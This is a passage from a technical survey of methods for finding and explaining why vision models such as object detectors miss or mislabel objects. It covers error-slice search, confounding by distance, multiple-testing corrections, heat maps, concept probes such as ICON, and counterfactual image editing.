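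The vision-language model then receives each object's image and box coordinates and answers whether the object fits the hypothesis. The method uses the strength of the two possible answers to compute a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Here "yes" and "no" stand for the model's raw outputs for those words. If "yes" is ahead by 2, the score is 0.88.

Zhang and colleagues reason that if the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. They keep objects with a score above 0.5, sort them, and slide a window along the list. They fit a straight line to the errors against the scores in every window with at least five objects. The hypothesis passes if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

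Using the steepest slope from many windows makes a chance trend more likely to pass the test. Suppose a window contains five objects with scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. If the detector's only error is on the highest-scoring object, the slope is 1.6, and if it is on the second highest, the slope is 0.8. Both are well above the threshold of 0.2. If errors hit 30% of objects at random, about a third of such windows pass, and the chance that at least one of ten separate windows passes is 98%. Larger windows would give steadier slopes. In practice, the test did reject some hypotheses, including one about very distant cars.

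The test can also miss a real cause, because it leaves out objects that don't fit the hypothesis and so has no comparison group. If a pole raised the miss rate from 10% to 60% regardless of the model's confidence that a pole was there, the line above a score of 0.5 would be flat and the hypothesis would fail. The score measures that confidence, which for a pole is not the same as how much pole is present.

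Zhang and colleagues also tried Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently errors increase with the score. They required a correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real association. A correlation of 0.5 needs about 16 objects to reach that p-value, so a hypothesis based on only a handful of objects is less likely to pass. The F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of the accepted hypotheses, was 0.78 with this test and 0.77 with the steepest slope. The rank correlation seems the better choice because it performs as well and gives a p-value that researchers can correct for the number of hypotheses.

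### The GESD benchmark and model repair

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built GESD, a benchmark with about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three senior researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, then defined 21 error slices for each task. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices. For every object outside the slices, the researchers replaced the models' output with the correct answer, so GESD lacks the unexplained errors that would complicate a search on a real detector.

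For detection, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for *HiBug2* (2025), which tags objects with attributes and searches for combinations of tags. GH-ESD did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false alarms (0.64). Hypotheses from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, and those from the dataset alone scored 0.21. Most of the method's success therefore comes from failures that a language model can guess without looking at the images.

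Precision at 10 measures whether a slice contains the right objects, so a slice can score well even if its description is wrong. The hypothesis "out of focus person" scored 0.9 for the slice that the researchers had defined as people in cars whom the detector missed. In the segmentation tests, "airplanes with custom paint jobs" scored 0.9 for a slice of partly hidden aeroplanes. An engineer who trusted these descriptions would collect images of blurred people and painted aeroplanes. GH-ESD matched every slice except the one of surfboards on land that the segmentation model missed. That slice is also the most similar to the boat on its trailer.

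Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair a Faster R-CNN detector using the hypothesis "bicycle partially occluded by a person". On a 0–100 scale, its AP for bicycles was 27.2 before retraining, 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images, and 33.6 after retraining that used the hypothesis to divide the images into groups and reweight them.

The gain is large, but the two kinds of retraining also differed in other ways. The version with the hypothesis used five times the learning rate. It also started with equal weight for every object class, with and without the occluded bicycles, which by itself gives rare classes more influence. It was meant to shift weight towards groups with high losses, but the steps were so small that a group with a loss 1 point higher throughout would have gained only about 2% in weight over the roughly 2,000 updates. Repeating the retraining with the same settings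 and a random division of the images would show how much the hypothesis contributed.

### Explaining clusters of errors in words

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters errors before describing them. For each missed object or false alarm, it computes one embedding of the box and another of a region twice its size, then clusters the combined embeddings. A vision-language model answers questions about each error, and a language model summarises the answers into an explanation for the cluster.

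The explanations can be wrong. For one slice of false alarms, the explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that these objects had hidden part of a real dog, or that the detector had drawn a box around only part of the dog.

Users can also test their own ideas. One of six experts in a study suspected that snow harmed car detection and searched for it. The resulting slice had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, compared with the detector's overall recall of 0.78, but this is weak evidence that snow is a serious problem. The slice contained 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars, which implies only 3 correct detections. The search also covered only errors, and VISLIX then added correct detections whose embeddings were close to them, so the slice left out any car in snow that the detector found easily and that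 looked different from the missed ones.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes this as a general weakness, citing Johnson and colleagues' finding that models that do badly on a discovered slice often do not do badly on all examples of the concept. The remedy for the snow slice is to collect every car in snow, whether the detector found or missed it, before calculating recall.

### Predicting through named concepts

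Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, argue that such explanations are unreliable because a separate model generates them. They use a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Researchers can change a predicted concept by hand and see how the predicted class changes.

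CB-SLICE uses these changes to select the concepts that most influence misclassified images. It clusters the errors by their predicted values for those concepts, then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which cluster an image belongs to. On Waterbirds, its precision at 10 was 0.78 with one method of training the bottleneck model and 0.83 with the other, compared with 0.72 and 0.62 for Domino. It also did well on three other classification datasets, though an older method matched it on one of them with one of the two training methods.

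Konforti and colleagues say the method finds the root causes of errors. In one Waterbirds slice, the model wrongly predicted "medium size" for landbirds and then labelled them waterbirds. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, as are all medium-sized birds with a lake behind them. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not determine its predictions.

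Changing a predicted concept by hand gives better evidence than co-occurrence because it directly tests whether the concept affects the model's output. But it identifies a cause inside the model, not in the picture. The part that predicts "medium size" receives the whole image, so the lake may have led to the wrong size. Removing the lake from the picture could correct the prediction, and changing the size value by hand would not reveal that.

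Changing the concepts that describe a cluster would move an image to another cluster but would not necessarily correct its label. In some slices, the model predicted every listed concept correctly but still chose the wrong class because that combination of concepts was rare in training. The error in those slices comes from the second step, in which the model chooses a class from the concepts.

CB-SLICE needs a complete set of accurate concept labels and a specially trained classifier. An ordinary detector has no layer of named concepts to change, so researchers would have to find the concepts in its activations.

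### Poles, distance and misses

Distance can confound all these searches, as in the earlier example with poles. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cars, and the detector misses 10% of near cars and 50% of far ones, whether or not there is a pole.

| Cars | With a pole | Missed | Without a pole | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near (600) | 60 | 6 (10%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| Far (400) | 240 | 120 (50%) | 160 | 80 (50%) |
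| All (1,000) | 300 | 126 (42%) | 700 | 134 (19%) |

The overall miss rate is 26%, so a tool would report cars with a pole as a slice with a miss rate 16 percentage points above average. It would report "far, with a pole" as 24 points above average, although the pole adds nothing to the effect of distance.

Stratifying means making the comparison separately at each distance and then averaging the differences:

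adjusted difference = 0.6 × (10% − 10%) + 0.4 × (50% − 50%) = 0

The weights are the shares of near and far cars. The unadjusted difference was 23 points, and all of it came from distance.

VCR's removal of overlapping slices could help here too. If the table included distance, "far" would have a miss rate of 50% and rank above "pole". It would also cover 240 of the 300 cars with poles, so VCR would by default drop "pole" for overlapping so heavily with a worse slice. But VCR would also drop a concept that has a real effect of its own if most of the cars with that concept were far away.

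With several confounders, matching is more practical than a table. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) used matching to study a segmentation model on simulated street scenes. The model did badly on two of the simulator's numbered 3D pedestrians, 9 and 23. They paired each pedestrian with the most similar one of another type, based on features such as distance, visibility and size.

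| Comparison with pedestrian 4 | Gap in mean IoU, all | Gap in mean IoU, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| Pedestrian 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |

Pedestrian 9 had mostly appeared in difficult positions, so more training images of that figure would probably not help much. For pedestrian 23, the gap remained, so the figure itself is a likely cause. The comparison left out pedestrians that the model had missed completely, so it measures only how well the model outlined the ones it detected.

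Researchers also have to choose what to hold constant. A pole does not change how far away a car is, but it may reduce how much of the car is visible. If poles cause misses by hiding part of the car, comparing only cars with the same visible area would remove the effect being studied.

### Poor records and small groups

Stratifying fails if nobody recorded the confounder, and it works badly if the record is inaccurate. Suppose a rough estimate of distance puts 20% of the 1,000 cars in the wrong group. Among cars labelled near, the detector misses 30% of those with a pole and 13% of those without. Among cars labelled far, it misses 48% and 32%. The gap is still 17 points in the near group and 16 in the far group, compared with 23 originally, so distance appears to have been ruled out.

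Errors in the concept labels can also distort the results. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used the vision-language model CLIP to label portraits and then searched for slices in which a classifier failed to recognise a person. The worst slice was people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP was unreliable at judging pale skin, and that slice disappeared after a correction for label quality. Hats remained a weakness, and the classifier often labelled portraits with them "artifact". CLIP's labels also understated the error rate for women in hats, which was 38% with those labels and 69% with the dataset's own annotations.

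The correction used the labels' estimated precision and assumed that labelling mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. The researchers found that this assumption is not always true. For example, a blurred image might cause the labeller to report a pole that isn't there and the detector to miss the car.

A small slice may contain too few examples to estimate a miss rate reliably, even with perfect records. With 50 cars instead of 1,000 and the same proportions, only 3 near cars would have a pole. One miss among them would give a miss rate of 33% instead of 10%, and the chance of at least one miss is 27%. Dividing the 3 cars further by lighting or crowding would leave some groups empty.

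### Testing thousands of slices

Every additional concept in a search is another opportunity for a chance result. With n attributes and at most T possible values for each, HiBug2 gives the maximum number of slices as

Σ C(n, i) × T^i, for i from 1 to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attributes. Nine yes-or-no attributes produce 18 single slices and 36 × 4 = 144 pairs, or 162 in total, even before any combinations of three. If none of them had any connection to errors, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 8.

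In the comparison on GESD, HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices and GH-ESD produced 102. If each of the 3,666 slices contained ten cars and the detector missed 26% of cars at random, the chance of it missing at least six of the ten in a given slice would be 2.4%. About 88 slices would therefore have a miss rate of 60% or more by chance. These would appear at the top of a list sorted by miss rate.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 3,666 slices, the p-value must then be below 0.000014, and a slice of ten cars would pass only if the detector missed all ten. The correction prevents nearly all false discoveries but also misses most real effects in small slices.

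The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p(i) ≤ (i / m) × q

where i is the position in the list, m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable share of false discoveries. It accepts that result and all those before it. With q = 0.05 and 3,666 slices, the tenth p-value must be below 0.00014, ten times the Bonferroni limit. GH-ESD's results with the rank correlation stayed stable under this procedure. The correction must count every slice and window that the search tried, including those that it discarded after looking at the errors.

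Another option is to search one half of the images and test only the most promising slices on the other half. With 20 slices, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0025. The second half also gives a less biased estimate of how poorly the detector performs on each slice, because the slices that rank worst in a search do so partly by chance.

None of these corrections removes confounding. In the example with 1,000 cars, the difference between cars with and without a pole is about 7.6 times its standard error. This is far too large to be chance and would pass all of these tests, even though adding or removing a pole would have no effect. Ten times as many cars would raise the ratio to about 24 without removing the confounding.

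## Examining the network: concepts it encodes and concepts it uses

Searches for error slices can't show whether a pole affected the detector or only stood beside cars that were hard to detect. The detector's internal computation is more direct evidence. A network encodes a concept if someone can read the concept from its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from image to output. It uses the concept if changing it in the activations changes the output. A detector may encode poles because they are part of the street but not use them to score cars.

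### Heat maps from masked images

D-RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues used to link taps with sinks, produces heat maps for any detector without access to its activations. It lays a coarse grid over the image, usually 16 by 16 cells, hides about half of the cells at random, and runs the detector on what remains. It repeats this 5,000 times. In each masked copy, it finds the candidate that best matches the original detection, where

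match = IoU × similarity of class probabilities × objectness

A candidate with an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 has a match of 0.36. A pixel's value on the heat map is the sum of the matches for the copies in which that pixel is visible. Suppose the average match for a sink is 0.5 when the tap is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden. The tap is visible in about 2,500 copies, so its pixels score 1,250, while pixels that don't affect the match score 2,500 × 0.4 = 1,000.

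The reference box does not have to come from the detector, so the method also works for missed objects. When one detector missed a backpack, the map highlighted the straps. The detector had therefore responded to part of the backpack and probably failed at a later step, such as removing duplicate boxes. A map with no clear highlights would suggest that the detector never learned the features it needed.

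To check the maps against a known shortcut, Petsiuk and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector on COCO images with a coloured dot at one corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign. On images without dots, AP for these two classes fell by 11% and 13%. When they moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector sometimes produced a false alarm on empty background, and the heat map highlighted the dot. When they moved it inside the box, the predicted box became narrower. The dot therefore affected where the detector placed its boxes as well as how it labelled them, and a test on classifiers could not have revealed the effect on placement.

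### Regions that matter together

D-RISE averages over random masks, so a region can look unimportant if it matters mainly in combination with another. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) introduces VX-CODE, a method that starts with a blank image and adds patches of the photograph. At each step, it tries every available patch together with those already in place and keeps the one that brings the output closest to the original detection.

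Suppose one patch of a surfboard gives a match of 0.5 on its own, a second board patch gives 0.45, and a patch of sea gives 0.1. If the two board patches together give 0.55, but the first board patch and the sea together give 0.9, VX-CODE adds the sea next, whereas a ranking of single patches would put it last. In a real photograph of a surfboard, the rear of the board and the sea outside the box mattered most for the class, while the front and rear of the board mattered most for the position of the box.

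Yamauchi and colleagues also planted a shortcut by training DETR on images with a square marker just outside the box around every labelled object. Other training images showed objects with neither markers nor labels, so DETR learned to treat those objects as background. Its AP (multiplied by 100) at an IoU cut-off of 0.5 was 83.4 on test images with markers and 34.7 on images without them. This gap is far larger than the loss from the coloured dots, probably because only this training set penalised the detection of unmarked objects. In several examples, D-RISE highlighted little besides the marker, while VX-CODE highlighted both the marker and the object.

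VX-CODE also did better than D-RISE at reproducing ordinary detections from a few patches. For DETR on COCO, VX-CODE scored 0.90 and D-RISE scored 0.84, where 1 is the best score. Some of this advantage arises because VX-CODE chooses its patches to maximise the same match that the test measures.

VX-CODE can also explain a wrong label. For a horse that a detector had labelled "bird", it selected patches of the animal's body and of a tree outside the box. For a dog labelled "bird", it selected the sky, which Yamauchi and colleagues attribute to the many training photographs of birds against the sky. These results show that the animal and its surroundings, placed in a mostly blank image, are enough to reproduce the error, but the detector might not have recognised the horse even without the tree. If a box covers no more than a fifth of the image, VX-CODE only tries patches within a seventh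 of the image's width and height from the box, so it can't detect the influence of anything further away.

### From a detection to internal channels

A heat map that highlights the tree doesn't show whether the detector responded to its leaves, its colour or the vertical edge of its trunk. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) therefore traces detections to individual channels inside the network, which are the parallel grids of numbers that make up a layer. Its method, L-CRP, treats each channel as one concept.

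L-CRP starts with the class score of a single box and passes it backwards through the network as "relevance". Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed from j to i = (contribution of i to j / total of all contributions to j) × relevance of j

If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. People name a channel by looking at the image regions for which it was most relevant. Passing back the relevance of that channel alone produces a heat map for one concept.

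Relevance differs from activation, because a channel can be highly active in response to something that has no bearing on a given box. Dreyer and colleagues tested this by switching off channels one after another. The class score fell faster when they started with the most relevant channels than with the most active ones. For YOLOv6, their measure of the fall was 1.42 when channels were ranked by one version of the relevance method and 0.82 when they were ranked by activation.

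A channel's context score is the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object's box, from 0 to 1. Each channel needs a separate score for each class, because the same channel can describe an object in one case and its background in another. One channel in YOLOv6, for example, responded to wavy textures such as birds' feathers, blankets on beds and the water around boats. To check the scores, the researchers replaced backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The scores typically differed from the measured change by 16 to 17 percentage points for the two detectors, compared with 38 to 41 points for scores based on activations.

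They then intervened on suspected shortcuts. In one photograph, channels that respond to dogs were relevant to the detection of a frisbee, and YOLOv6 missed the frisbee after the researchers painted out the dog. Across images with both a dog and a frisbee, switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee's raw class score by about 6%, but it made no significant difference in images without a dog. A 6% drop is small, since a raw score of 2 would become 1.88, lowering the probability from 0.88 to 0.87. The selected channels may carry only part of the dog's influence, or painting out the dog may have affected the frisbee's detection in another way.

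Switching off the channels for people affected surfboard detection more than switching off the surfboard channels affected person detection. In some images, the detector missed the surfboard when the person channels were off. Dreyer and colleagues point out that 97% of surfboards in the training data appear with a person, while only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. In the boat calculation, however, these percentages would not create a difference. The odds ratio between two things is symmetric, so losing either cue would divide the odds of the other object by the same factor. The difference more likely comes from training, where a surfboard cue would correct errors on very few people, so the detector would learn it less thoroughly.

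### Reading concepts with probes

Most other internal evidence comes from classifiers. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict from one layer's activations whether a concept is present. If the probe does well on new images, the layer encodes the concept in some form. A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction in activation space that separates images with the concept from images without it. In the usual test, researchers calculate whether a small step in this direction would raise or lower the class score. If it would raise the score for half of the images and lower it for the rest, the concept has no consistent effect.

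A successful probe shows that a layer encodes a concept, but later layers may not use it. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, a for the shape of a car and b for the presence of a pole, and the car's score is 3a + 0b. A probe can identify poles perfectly from b, but b doesn't affect the score.

A probe can also succeed by detecting a correlated concept. Among the 1,000 cars in the earlier example, 300 had a pole beside them, and 240 of those were far away. If a layer encodes only distance, a probe can predict "pole" for every far car and be right for 240 of the 300 cars with a pole (80%) and 540 of the 700 without one (77%). The CAV for poles would actually represent distance. Moving along it would change the car's score, so the test would give false evidence that the detector uses poles.

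### How ICON divides a layer's variance

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) deals with correlated concepts by analysing them all together. The method, ICON, estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome. The outcome is the quantity the network should predict, such as the correct diagnosis.

1. Researchers label a set of images with every concept they can, run the network on them, and record the layer's activations.
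2. A technique called partial least squares finds the weighted combination of activations and the weighted combination of concepts that vary together most strongly. It subtracts this pair and looks for the next, stopping when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. For each pair, ICON ranks the concepts by their weights. Starting with the largest, it records how much variance each concept explains beyond those ranked above it.
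4. ICON adds up each concept's contributions over all pairs. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

The result is a complete division of the layer's variance:

shares of all concepts + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

In the example with 1,000 cars, the correlation between poles and distance is 0.535. If distance explains 80% of a layer's variance and poles have no influence of their own, poles analysed alone would still appear to explain 0.535² × 80%, or about 23%. ICON counts distance first and attributes the full 80% to it. Poles explain nothing further, so ICON attributes 0% to them. But if nobody had recorded distance, ICON would attribute the 23% to poles. Stratification also can't correct for a variable that nobody recorded.

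### ICON's error in simulation

To measure how often ICON credits the wrong concept, Rane and colleagues needed networks whose real dependencies they knew. They generated small images of coloured shapes with a program that let them set every cause. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images, and another 60 had no effect but were correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and found the true importance of each concept by changing it in the program and measuring how the activations responded. They then gave ICON and seven other methods 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

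The table shows the median error, meaning the share of total importance that a method assigns to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

As the correlation between a concept with no influence and one with real influence rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to the concept with no influence grew by a factor of 8 to 12. With ICON, it grew by a factor of 1.2 at most. ICON's error in the second-to-last layer stayed near 0.20 as the number of concepts rose from 5 to 100, and it leveled off with about 250 images. The closest rival needed about 5,000 images to match ICON.

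These are large improvements, but an error of 0.22 still means that more than a fifth of the importance is assigned to the wrong concepts. The simulation also suited ICON, which credits shared variance to the strongest concept. All the real influences on the images were independent, so this never took much credit from a weaker real influence. In street scenes, real influences often overlap. If distance and poles both caused misses, ICON could assign much of the effect of poles to distance.

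### Skin-cancer and brain-scan models

The next test used photographs of skin. Rane and colleagues inserted an artificial microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a classifier on each version of the data. As the lens became more common in training, its importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses. The classifiers also depended on it more, gaining 0.2 percentage points of accuracy from the lens when it was in 10% of the melanoma images and 7.0 points when it was in 90%.

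ICON's shares are comparable between layers, so they can show where a network discards a concept. A classifier trained on images without the lens still encoded it in its early layers, because the test images contained it, but later layers filtered it out. In a classifier trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, a large share remained at the output.

The researchers then tested the classifier trained without the lens on sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers every time. The linear probe gave it up to 12%, and its score rose with the correlation in the test images. A second test used a timestamp that was absent from every classifier's training images. ICON again stayed below 1%, while one type of CAV gave the timestamp about 9% and another varied between 0.5%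 and 11%.

Rane and colleagues assume that the correct answer in these tests is zero because the classifier could not have learned the cue. But as with surgical ink, an unfamiliar mark might change the output without any learned association. Inserting the lens into benign images and recording the change in the melanoma score would have measured this effect directly.

ICON also gave useful results on brain scans, where nobody knew which concepts the network used. One network identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while the probe also rated several health measures as important. When the researchers retrained the network on a subset of scans in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, though the smaller training set may explain some of the fall.

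A second network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to true age and left about 22% unexplained. To see whether ICON or the probe was right, Rane and colleagues took the eight concepts that either method had ranked highest after age. They tested whether the network's estimate depended on each one after accounting for age and the other seven. The estimate depended on the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use, which were ICON's top three. They found no such dependence for employment status, sex or household income, which only the probe had ranked highly.

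### Limits of ICON for explaining misses

Rane and colleagues tested classifiers and the age-estimating network, but no detector. ICON also assumes that concepts relate linearly to activations. Anything the network encodes nonlinearly ends up in the unexplained share, along with concepts that nobody labelled. The unexplained 22% in the age network could therefore include a shortcut that ICON can't identify.

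A small share of variance can also hide a serious problem with a rare object. If a concept appears in a fraction p of cases and changes the score by d standard deviations, it explains roughly

share = p × (1 − p) × d²

of the score's variance. An unusual charging post that stands beside 1% of cars and lowers their scores by a full standard deviation would explain only about 1%. For the cars in question, that fall could easily decide whether the detector finds them.

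Detectors are also difficult to analyse in practice because the activations for a whole street scene contain information about every car in it. Researchers would need to analyse the features of each candidate detection separately. A missed car may have no candidate, so they would have to take its features from the location of the annotated box. Otherwise, the analysis would leave out some of the errors it was meant to explain.

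### Cues that spread through the network

A network can also encode a shortcut's visual patterns without relying on them. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) used automated concept discovery to trace a classifier's shortcut through its layers and find the visual patterns behind it. The patterns predicted the label in biased data but lost their value when the correlation changed. A model trained without the bias still encoded the same patterns as distinct and localised, and they predicted the label again once the test data contained the shortcut. Neither the presence of the patterns nor their ability to predict the label would therefore reveal which model had learned the shortcut. Targeted interventions that weakened the patterns did change how much the predictions relied on them, which is much better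 evidence of use.

The patterns remained traceable in one place through most layers and weakened only in the final stage, where pooling removes spatial detail. But a cue's effect can spread elsewhere well before that. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on pairs of images, one with a cue and one without. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without it, then let the network finish. They measured

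share of effect removed = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

If the class score is 8 with the cue, 5 without it and 5.6 after the replacement, the replacement has removed 80% of the cue's effect. A score of 7.7 would mean it had removed only 10%.

The tests used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of car images in which the background and a second object are planted cues. In 86% to 93% of cases, the share fell to a low level at some layer, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network, and stayed there. After that point, the activations at the cue's original location no longer controlled the cue's effect. In Waterbirds, the cue was the entire background, so most of the remaining effect must have passed through the activations at the bird's location or, in a transformer, through a token that summarises the whole image.

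The subtitle of Wang and Lu's paper, which states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", refers to removal partway through the computation. If a photograph never contained the cue, the network has no trace of it to use. The result matters for experiments that blank out part of a detector's activations, as in the earlier test with roads. If researchers blank out the road only in a late layer, information about it may already have reached the features of the cars, in which case they would underestimate how much the detector depends on the road.

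### Workers near excavators

A network can also use the right information but give it too little weight. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, had two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, judge whether a worker on a construction site was in danger from an excavator. Zhou made 355 pairs of images by pasting the same worker near the excavator in one and far from it in the other.

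| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUC for near versus far | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pairs in which the near scene had the higher hazard score | 79% | 73% |
| Far scenes wrongly labelled hazardous | 74% | 100% |
| Effect of adding a worker, relative to moving the worker closer | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

The probe results suggest that both models encoded the worker's distance, although a probe could partly succeed by using the worker's position in the picture if distant workers tended to appear near the edges. The second row is better evidence because it shows that distance affected the score in the right direction. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's rate of hazard warnings fell to 11%.

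The last row compares two changes in the score:

ratio = [score(worker far) − score(no worker)] / [score(worker near) − score(worker far)]

A model can have a ratio above 1 and still make no mistakes. For example, a model that scores an empty site −10, a distant worker −2 and a close worker +2 has a ratio of 2, but it makes no mistakes if it warns only when the score is above 0. These models failed because a distant worker usually pushed the score above 0. With scores of −1.5, 0.9 and 1.9, for instance, the ratio is 2.4 and the distant worker triggers a false warning.

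Lowering the whole scale would remove some false warnings but also miss some real hazards. Zhou instead made the decision depend on the distance information inside the model, which raised the share of safe scenes that Qwen judged correctly from 36% to 58% without reducing the share of hazards it found. Interventions on individual attention heads and neurons did not remove the bias. These models answer a question about a whole scene, but a detector could make a similar mistake if a nearby companion raised an object's score more than the object's own appearance did.

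### Shortcuts in learned weights

All of these methods need images that show the suspected concept. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, which looks for shortcuts in a classifier's weights instead. BEE relies on models such as CLIP, which represent images and words in the same space. Before training, the weights for "fire truck" are the embedding of those words. Training changes these weights, and BEE checks which unrelated concepts they have moved towards. It ranks each concept by how much more similar it is to the weights of that class than to those of the least similar class.

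For a classifier trained on ImageNet, BEE identified a link between firemen and the class "fire truck". The classifier was then tested on 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. It labelled every peafowl correctly in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it predicted "fire truck" 93.4% of the time although there was no truck. The consistent choice of "fire truck" points to a learned association rather than a general distraction from the bird. BEE can find such associations even when the training and validation images contain no counterexamples. It has been tested only on classification, but it may also suit detectors that accept class names as free text, because they too compare images with words.

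### Experiments to repeat on detectors

For detectors, the best internal evidence so far comes from the planted markers and from switching off the channels for dogs and people. Both interventions show that something outside an object can change its detection. ICON could make such experiments more efficient by shortening the list of concepts to test. If a search for error slices found 20 suspect concepts near missed cars, researchers could start with the ones that still had a noticeable share in the last layers, then check rare concepts separately.

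Researchers first need to check ICON on a detector with a known shortcut. They could train one detector on images in which poles usually stand beside cars and another on images in which poles and cars are unrelated. ICON should give poles a large share in the features of car candidates only for the first detector, even if both are tested on images with the same correlation between poles and cars. Researchers could then move the poles in those images to test whether ICON's shares predict the change in the number of missed cars.

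Wang and Lu's replacement test would be especially informative when a detector misses a car only if a pole is beside it. Researchers could replace the activations around the pole with those from the same area in a copy of the scene without the pole, one layer at a time. If the detector then finds the car, they could record whether the replacement created a new candidate or raised the score of an existing one, which accuracy on whole images can't show.

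## Editing a concept in or out of an image to measure its effect

Researchers need two copies of the same scene, one with a pole and one without, to replace the activations around the pole. They can also run the detector on both copies and compare the results. Any difference must come from the edit, although the edit may have changed more than the pole.

### The effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept on a classifier. It is the average output when someone sets the concept to be present, minus the average output when they set it to be absent, with everything else unchanged. For a detector's misses, this becomes

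effect of the pole = P(miss | do(pole)) − P(miss | do(no pole))

An experiment with images of a single coloured bar shows why editing the concept matters. A network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and in its training data 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Swapping a bar's colour did not change the prediction, so the effect of colour was zero. The usual test with concept activation vectors nevertheless gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

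The effect of a concept depends on how the concept is added to the image, since a pole at the kerb may matter less than a pole in the middle of a lane. The definition of this effect also assumes that one concept can change while all others stay the same, which is not always possible. For example, adding a pole in front of a road hides part of the road.

An average can also hide opposite effects. If a pole makes the detector miss 12 cars in 100 but helps it find 12 others, the average effect is zero even though the pole changed the result for 24 cars. *CEBaB* (2022), which studies language models, therefore defines an effect for a single input. For one car, the pole's effect on misses is 1 if the detector misses the car only with the pole there, −1 if it misses the car only without the pole, and 0 otherwise.

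Necessity and sufficiency are also different measures of a concept's effect. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 100 cars that have a pole beside them. After someone erases the poles, it misses only 10 of those 30 and finds all the other cars. The pole was necessary for 20 of the 30 misses (67%), so erasing poles would prevent most of them. But the pole was sufficient to cause a miss for only 20 of the 90 cars that the detector finds without one (22%), so adding a pole usually does no harm.

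### Adding a placebo edit

A generator that paints over a pole also changes the texture, sharpness and noise of that part of the image. A placebo edit, which makes a similar change without adding or removing the concept, measures how much these side effects alone influence the detector.

1. Choose images that show both the target and the concept, whether or not the detector found the target.
2. In one copy, erase the concept and restore the original pixels everywhere outside the edited region.
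3. In another copy, use the same generator to repaint a region of equal area and similar shape, at the same distance from the target, that does not contain the concept.
4. Run the detector on all three versions at the same threshold. Record whether it finds the target, the target's score and whether any candidate covers it.
5. Compare the versions of each image with one another, then average the differences.

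Choosing only missed targets would bias the comparison between original and edited images. If every target starts as a miss, the number of misses can only fall, and any small change can push a score from just below the threshold to above it. Choosing only detected targets, as Aghakishiyeva and colleagues did with seals, creates the opposite bias.

Suppose the detector misses 60 of 200 targets in the original images (30%), 36 after the erasure (18%) and 54 after the placebo (27%). The miss rate falls by 12 percentage points after the erasure and by 3 after the placebo. The effect of the concept is therefore about 9 points, assuming that both edits disturb the image equally.

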